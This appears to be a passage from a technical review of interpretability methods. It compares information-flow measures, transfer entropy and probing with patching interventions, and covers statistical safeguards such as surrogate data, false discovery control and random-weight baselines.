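Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, object that Granger causality and transfer entropy can show that one part of a system predicts another, but not what the shared information is about. They prefer to follow a chosen variable, the message $M$, from input to output. They had already shown that in some networks with feedback, Granger causality can be larger in the direction opposite to the message's flow, even with perfect recordings.

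Their main requirement is that information about the message cannot vanish from the system at one step and reappear later. Ordinary mutual information doesn't meet it. If one neuron carries a coin flip $W$ and another carries $M \oplus W$, neither shares any information with $M$, but together they determine it. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, therefore define the M-information flow of a neuron $V$ as

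$$F_M(V) = \max_{S}\, I(M;V \mid S)$$

where $S$ can be any set of neurons in the same layer, including the empty set. In the example, both neurons have a flow of 1 bit. For a connection (or edge) with weight $w$ that leaves $V$, the flow is $|w|\,F_M(V)$.

Venkatesh and colleagues admit that multiplying by the weight is a heuristic. It also makes the flow on an edge depend on how the network's weights are scaled, a problem that noisy and binned estimates share. Taking the maximum over sets of other neurons in the layer is another obstacle in large networks. The number of sets to try for each neuron rises from four in a layer of three neurons to about $10^{924}$ in a layer of GPT-2 small.

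### Two counterexamples

The same paper gives two reasons why the flow may not match the effect of an intervention. A neuron can carry a lot of information about the message while all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it has no effect on the output. The edge version of the measure handles this case, because the flow on an edge with zero weight is zero. But it would still give a misleading result if the neuron fed only neurons in the next layer that have no effect themselves.

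Conversely, a neuron with no information about the message can control whether the message reaches the output. Suppose that $M$ is 0 or 1 and an independent neuron $W$ is 0 or −2, with both values equally likely in each case, and that the output is $\max(0, M+W)$. The output equals $M$ when $W$ is 0, and is 0 when $W$ is −2. If no other neuron in the layer combines $M$ and $W$, then $W$ has no M-information flow. Yet removing $W$ raises the information that the output carries about $M$ from 0.31 bits to 1 bit.

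These cases rule out a general guarantee, so Venkatesh and colleagues turned to an experiment.

### Pruning small networks

In one study, researchers trained classifiers on biased data and followed two messages through them, the correct label and a protected attribute such as sex. They wanted the output to reveal less about the protected attribute but remain accurate. In their first dataset, which was artificial, two of the three input features depended on the protected attribute. They trained 100 copies of a network with three inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and two outputs, each with different starting weights.

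To estimate information, they trained a second classifier to guess the message from a neuron's activations. If the message has two equally common values and the guesses are right with probability $a$, then the activations carry at least $1-H_b(a)$ bits about it, where $H_b(a)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. An accuracy of 90% means at least 0.531 bits. They calculated conditional information as the difference between two such lower bounds, and replaced negative results with zero. This difference can be higher or lower than the true conditional information.

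They then removed one edge at a time and measured the change in accuracy and bias. The table gives the correlation between the flow on an edge and the change after its removal. Removing an important edge lowers accuracy or bias, so a good predictor would have a correlation close to −1.

| Network | Accuracy, by layer | Bias, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
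| Census incomes, small network | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census incomes, larger network | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| MNIST digits | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

The flow accounts for at most 59% of the variance in the effects. In the MNIST network it accounts for at most 4%, and three of the ten correlations have the wrong sign. The abstract's answer to the title's question is yes, with no mention of the MNIST result.

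Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing a single edge rarely matters in such a large network, though this one had only five hidden layers of six neurons each. Another possible cause is the estimator they used for MNIST, which is faster but assumes Gaussian variables and had given erratic results on the artificial data. Correlations were weak in the last layer of every network, probably because the two outputs encode the same answer and each edge connects to only one of them.

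The measure was more useful for choosing groups of edges or neurons. In a separate experiment, the researchers gradually shrank the weights of the edges or neurons with the most information about the protected attribute relative to the label. On the artificial data, this cut bias by almost 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Choosing those with the most information about the label relative to the protected attribute raised the bias. On the census data, random choices gave results between those of the two rankings. The MNIST network showed similar trade-offs but needed more pruning.

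Some of the success with edges may come from the weights, because removing an edge with a large weight tends to matter more, whatever information it carries. Venkatesh and colleagues report no comparison with weight size alone. However, their ranking of whole neurons ignores weights, and pruning neurons generally worked better than pruning edges, so the information estimates seem to have contributed something.

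The observational measures did not save computation here. The full analysis of the artificial data, including training, took over 11 hours with the classifier-based estimates. With the Gaussian estimates, calculating the flows and the trade-offs took under two minutes, so the classifiers probably accounted for most of those hours. Each network had 15 edges, so removing them one by one needs only 15 extra runs over the data. Venkatesh and colleagues were mainly interested in brains, where interventions are scarce and sometimes irreversible, and a rough shortlist of targets could be worth hours of computing there.

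### A microprocessor with known wiring

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a chip whose workings engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated all 3,510 of its switching transistors as it started the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

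"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested Granger causality on a simulated chip running video games. It averaged the transistors' switching within five regions, as an electrode picks up the combined activity of many nearby neurons, and then computed conditional Granger causality between the regions using 20 past values. The analysis correctly found that the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals, affects the chip's status bits. It also found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for *Donkey Kong* it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

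Jonas and Kording don't count the right and wrong links, so their study has no error rate to compare with the one for evolved brains. Averaging whole regions probably caused some of the errors by hiding shared sources. But they had a complete recording of a noiseless system and concluded that more data would not have helped. The methods they tried revealed structure in the recordings but didn't explain how the chip processes information.

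The interventions were also misleading. Disabling each transistor in turn revealed 186 whose loss stopped only one of the three games from starting. A neuroscientist might call one of these a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", but the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. The intervention correctly identified which transistors a game needed, but it would be a mistake to treat that as their function. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* adds that damage in one place can affect distant places with no direct connection to it, so testing one element at a time can be confounded, much as correlations can.

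Another of their results resembles a common problem in research on language models. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of them was directly involved in setting it.

### Decodable but not used

Probing is probably the most common way to make claims about mutual information in transformers. The analyst trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from a layer's activations. By the same bound Venkatesh and colleagues used, an accurate probe proves that the activations carry information about the property, but not that later layers use it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not represent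 the word.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's vector almost surely identifies the whole prompt, so finding the information there is unsurprising. A probe's accuracy measures how easily a simple classifier can extract the property, but a probe may score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual control, which is to give words random labels and check that the probe does much worse on them.

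To test whether a model uses a property, researchers alter the decodable part of the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) did this in two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe along a single direction worked throughout layers 0 to 15, but the effect of altering that direction was far more localised, peaking at layer 5. The probe was perfectly accurate at layer 5, but its accuracy did not distinguish that layer from others. In part of the second model, BAGEL, a property was decodable in certain layers, but altering a single direction had no effect.

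*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. It split the probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ablating the features best aligned with the probe seldom changed the model's behaviour. Ablating features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often. The probe's weights alone were therefore poor predictors of which features the model used, but adding feature activity, which is also observational, improved the prediction.

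An intervention that has no effect is not conclusive either, because the model may store a duplicate of the property along another direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that ablating a single probe direction can't show whether the property is necessary. It found that the models did depend on the property when every direction from which a linear probe could read it was erased. The same objection applies to the null result in BAGEL, which also came from altering a single direction.

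In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* tested, the layer where the probe was most accurate differed from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

Millière and Buckner describe iterative nullspace projection, an established way of removing a property more completely. The analyst trains a linear probe, removes the direction it uses, and trains a new probe on what remains, repeating this until no probe can detect the property. If the model then performs worse, it probably used the property. The inference is weaker if the analyst removed many directions, because that may also have removed other information.

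Researchers can also move a representation across the probe's boundary instead of deleting it. In one experiment recounted by Millière and Buckner, this made the language model BERT treat a word as if it were inside or outside a relative clause, and the model's subject-verb agreement changed as linguistic theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because general damage is unlikely to produce the predicted change in both directions.

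Probes can also find information inside a model that its answers don't reflect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked language models whether one thing causes another, then repeated the question with cause and effect swapped. It compared a probe's reading with the model's answer to each question, and reports that models can encode the causal direction without expressing it in their yes-or-no answers.

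### Information flow routes against patching

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods for finding circuits on a common set of tasks, including the indirect object task, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. It covered 11 combinations of model and task, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

Each method ranks a model's edges or components by importance. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones as a circuit and replaces the activations of everything else with those from a second prompt. It measures faithfulness with the same ratio Arora and colleagues used, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model's preference for the right answer. The score below is the average distance from 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

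One of the methods, information flow routes, is observational. Despite its name, it does not use Shannon information. It is an attribution method, which divides credit for a vector among the components that contributed to it. Let $v$ be the vector that a component receives and $u$ the output of one of the earlier components that feed it. In the benchmark's version, the importance of $u$ is proportional to

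$$\max\big(\lVert v\rVert_1-\lVert u-v\rVert_1,\;0\big)$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $v$. Suppose a component receives $(4,2)$, the sum of $(6,2)$ from one source and $(-2,0)$ from another. The first source scores $6-2=4$. The second scores zero because $6-8$ is negative, even though removing it would raise the first number from 4 to 6.

The method can also give different results from mutual information. A component that writes the same large vector on every prompt can score highly, but its mutual information with any other variable is zero. Patching in its activation from another prompt would change nothing.

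| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Llama 3.1, indirect object | Llama 3.1, arithmetic | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Information flow routes did better than a random ranking in eight of the 11 combinations and worse in three. Attribution patching did far better in all 11.

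The comparison somewhat favours attribution patching, because the benchmark scores circuits using the same kind of replacement whose effect attribution patching estimates. This explains only a small part of the gap. When attribution patching instead estimated the effect of replacing activations with averages, its average score was 0.19, still much better than 0.61.

Information flow routes did well on a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit. They ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it with probability 0.71, the same as the version of attribution patching in the last row of the table. Exact patching of each edge scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching scored low because they had enough compute to run it on only a few examples, and because it tests each edge alone. An observational ranking can therefore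 identify the edges of a deliberately trained circuit fairly well and still do poorly at identifying which edges a naturally trained model needs for a task.

The main argument for information flow routes is speed. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), which presents software for displaying these routes, describes the method as about 100 times faster than typical patching. But attribution patching also avoids a separate run for each edge, so it offers most of the speed and much better predictions.

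*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The entries continued in this direction by combining or refining patching, gradient estimates and pruning. One team, for example, resampled the training data and discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign.

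*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes activation patching as the causal tool behind most methods for finding circuits. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have ranked a language model's edges by transfer entropy and compared the ranking with patching results. The benchmark accepts any list of importance scores for a model's edges, so such a test would be straightforward.

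## Which checks separate an influence from an artefact?

An estimated transfer entropy of 0.02 bits between two attention heads means little until the analyst knows what the same procedure gives for unconnected heads. Barnett and Bossomaier's theory gives the answer in simple cases. For two binary series with one past value of each and no real link, the probability that chance produces an estimate of at least $T$ nats from $n$ time steps is approximately

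$$p = e^{-nT}$$

This p-value is about one in a million for an estimate of 0.02 bits from 1,000 steps, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is 25% for the same estimate from 100 steps.

The theory requires a large sample, series whose statistics stay the same over time, and a model that includes every past value the target depends on. A language model's activations over a short text may not meet any of these conditions, so analysts often use surrogate data instead.

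### Surrogate data

To make surrogate data, the analyst alters the recording so that any link between the two heads disappears but other properties remain. The analyst then recomputes the measure on $B$ surrogates and counts how many reach the original value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, gives the standard formula:

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of surrogates that reach the original value}}{B+1}$$

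The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 surrogates and 0.0099 with 100. What a small p-value means depends on how the analyst made the surrogates:

| Surrogate | What stays the same | Artefacts that can still pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens of one head's series | Its values, and so its average on each prompt | Persistence, drift over the text, shared sources |
| Shift one series by many tokens | Its values and nearly all of their order | Drift over the text, shared sources |
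| Pair one head's series with the other head's series from a different prompt | The order of each series, and trends common to all prompts | Shared sources |

Shuffling tokens is the easiest method, but it fails when activations change slowly. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, use a formula that shows why. For two unrelated series of length $T$, the variance of their estimated correlation $r$ is approximately

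$$\operatorname{var}(r) \approx \frac1T\left(1+2\sum_{u=1}^{T-1}\frac{T-u}{T}\,\rho_X(u)\,\rho_Y(u)\right)$$

Here $\rho_X(u)$ is the correlation between values of $X$ that are $u$ steps apart. Suppose this correlation is $0.9^u$ for both series. The product of the two correlations is then $0.81^u$, and in a long series the bracket approaches $1+2\times0.81/0.19=9.5$. So 100 tokens are equivalent to about $100/9.5$, or 10 to 11, independent observations. Cliff and colleagues' version for short series gives about 12.

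With 100 independent observations, a correlation above 0.20 is significant at the 5% level. With 12, the threshold is 0.58. An analyst who uses 0.20 for these persistent series will find a "significant" link in about half of unrelated pairs. Shuffling one series leads to the same mistake because it removes that series' persistence. The sum in the formula is then close to zero, and the surrogate correlations vary only as much as they would with 100 independent observations.

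Granger causality, like transfer entropy, conditions on the target's past, but Cliff and colleagues found that its standard tests still gave far too many false positives when data were limited. On brain scans, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had actual rates above 80% for mutual information and above 65% for Granger causality. Filtering out each series' dependence on its own past before testing seldom fixed this. Their correction replaces the number of time steps with the effective number of observations, but it applies only to linear measures.

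Shifting one series in time, usually by wrapping values from the end back to the beginning, produces a surrogate that keeps the series' persistence. The shift must be long enough to break the alignment with the other series. At a one-step correlation of 0.9, values 20 tokens apart still have a correlation of 0.12. In a 100-token series, only the 61 shifts from 20 to 80 tokens move it at least 20 tokens in both directions, and neighbouring shifts give nearly identical surrogates. With many prompts, the analyst can choose a separate random shift for each, which gives far more combinations.

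If both heads' outputs drift as the text gets longer, shifting puts the two drifts out of step, so the heads look more strongly linked in the original recording than in the surrogates. Pairing series from different prompts keeps the drifts aligned. But if both heads respond to the topic of a prompt, this pairing removes the dependence created by the shared topic along with any real influence. A small p-value therefore shows at most that two heads are dependent, not that one influences the other.

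### How persistent are transformer activations?

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured persistence in five language models, from Pythia-160M to Gemma 2 9B, by comparing each layer's activation vectors for tokens at different distances from each other in the same text. The similarity faded within a few tokens in the earliest layers, but in the deepest layers it fell to a plateau that extended over the whole text.

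The plateau came from an offset common to all tokens of a text. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens within each text, the plateau remained but the decline with distance disappeared. Subtracting each text's average activation removed the plateau.

They also measured how long individual features stayed active. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run among each layer's 1,000 most active features grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. When they shuffled within texts, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. In all five models, some features had average runs of tens of tokens. These results concern features and whole layers, so an analyst still has to measure each attention head to find out whether 0.9 is realistic for it.

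The offset matters when an analyst pools tokens from many prompts. Sixty prompts of 100 tokens give 6,000 rows but only 60 independent offsets. If the offset accounts for half of each head's variance and the rest is fresh noise, the 6,000 rows carry about as much information as 230 independent observations. Subtracting each prompt's average solves this, but it also removes any real influence that acts through the offset.

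Persistence that varies with depth can also distort a map of the network. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) describes a similar problem in networks built from correlations between weather records, where the effective length of a record depends strongly on its location. In a transformer, a single significance threshold could give more false links in deeper layers just because their activations change more slowly. The analyst should therefore calculate a separate threshold for each pair.

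### Testing a million pairs

Running many tests produces many false links even when the p-values are correct. A model with 1,000 heads has 999,000 ordered pairs, so a 1% threshold would give about 9,990 false links if no heads were connected. For the 9,504 possible pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the same threshold would give about 95.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false link among 999,000 pairs to at most 5%, it requires a p-value below $5\times10^{-8}$ for each link. If the chi-squared theory applies, the required transfer entropy for the two binary series with 1,000 steps rises only from 0.007 bits at a 1% threshold to 0.024 bits.

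Most analysts can accept a few false links among many real ones, so they control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those reported. The usual procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share. The analyst then reports the first $k$ links. Suppose that $q$ is 5% and the procedure reports 1,000 of the 999,000 pairs. The threshold is then about 0.00005, at which chance would produce about 50 links, or 5% of those reported. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. Tests on heads that read the same residual stream are dependent, and not necessarily in a form that the guarantee covers.

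Surrogate testing works poorly with so many tests. With 100 surrogates, no p-value can be below 0.0099, so the procedure reports no links unless about 198,000 pairs each score higher than all their surrogates. To report a single link, the analyst would need about 20 million surrogates for that pair. The analyst can instead fit a formula to the surrogate values and extrapolate, but the result is only as accurate as the formula is for extremely rare values.

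It also helps to check whether links recur in subsamples. If the analyst splits the prompts into two halves and requires a p-value below 1% in each, chance produces about 100 links among 999,000 pairs, compared with 9,990 for a single test at that threshold. All tokens from a prompt must stay in the same half, because they are not independent. This check also exposes links that depend on a few unusual prompts, but weak real links may fail it because each half contains less data.

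Neither false discovery control nor subsampling removes links from shared sources, and more data only makes their p-values smaller.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* looks for similar errors by applying interpretability methods to networks with random weights.

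In its simplest example, some activation patterns in a randomly initialised BERT correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. As with the salmon, the tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, and a correction should remove these weak correlations.

Correction doesn't solve the harder cases, where a random network contains real information. In the paper, probes trained to detect sentiment in 1,000 sentences did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but their results at every layer were statistically indistinguishable from those for 100 copies with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The vectors that represent each token already contain much of this information, and random layers pass it on.

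A third experiment kept Pythia-160M's token vectors and randomised only its later layers. A linear regression on the token vectors alone predicted about 45% of the variance in the map coordinates of place names. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. By its final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the random versions. Training had therefore added something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

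The comparison with a dead salmon is imperfect for claims about influence, because a random network still computes. Its heads read from the residual stream and write to it, so changing an early head generally changes later ones. If transfer entropy gives the same map before and after training, the links may be real influences, but the map is not evidence that training created them.

Activations can also be persistent before training. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer on artificial sequences. Before training, the correlation between activations at different positions was positive in every layer, rising from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.066 in the fourth. The untrained heads spread their attention almost evenly, so different positions averaged many of the same earlier tokens.

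Training creates much of the overlap between heads that causes false links, so a map can be wrong even if it appears only after training. For example, the synergistic core emerged only during training, but slow, independent variation in some heads could still explain it.

Analysts can also randomise part of a network, such as only the layers between two heads, to test whether the link between the heads depends on what those layers learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several such controls need no more than one extra forward pass, so limited compute is rarely a good reason to omit them.

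### Networks with known circuits

An analyst can count false and missed links only in a network whose circuit is already known. Tracr, a tool from 2023, produces such networks by compiling short programs into the weights of a transformer. But these networks are unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their activations for the task.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 transformers that are closer to ordinary ones. Of these, 85 implement programs compiled with Tracr, and one implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Training used interchange interventions to enforce two rules. Replacing a circuit component's activation must change the output as the program predicts, and replacing any other component's activation must leave the output unchanged. Without the second rule, components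 outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

The match depends on the type of intervention. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with averages or with values from other inputs had little effect, but setting some of them to zero had an effect.

They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits, none of which measures information. One of these, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that researchers had identified by hand, had found little difference between the two.

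A test of transfer entropy on such networks could proceed as follows:

1. Choose compiled networks with few possible inputs. Four symbols in five positions give only 1,024 inputs, so the analyst can run them all and calculate exact probabilities. Any error then comes from the measure rather than from the sample.
2. For every pair of components in different layers, calculate mutual information and conditional transfer entropy from the earlier to the later one, with layer depth as time.
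3. Repeat this on InterpBench networks with a limited sample, using surrogates and controlling the false discovery rate.
4. Count missed and false links, and compare the results with those from correlation and from patching.

The last step needs patching because a known circuit includes only the connections that matter to the output. A head outside the circuit may still read from a head inside it, which is a real influence even if no later component uses the result. Patching every pair is feasible in networks this small. The InterpBench network for indirect object identification has six layers of four heads, giving 240 pairs of heads in different layers.

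The nearest existing results are Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's tests on evolved artificial brains, whose error rates may not apply to transformers.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the InterpBench networks are very small and perform one task each, so a method that works on them may not work on a language model. They argue that failure is more informative, because a method that fails on these networks won't work on larger ones. Ordinary attribution patching may be an exception. It did poorly on InterpBench, possibly because the training had made gradients unusually small, but was among the best methods on the naturally trained models in the later MIB benchmark. If transfer entropy failed on InterpBench, the analyst would still have to rule out the networks' unusual training as the cause.
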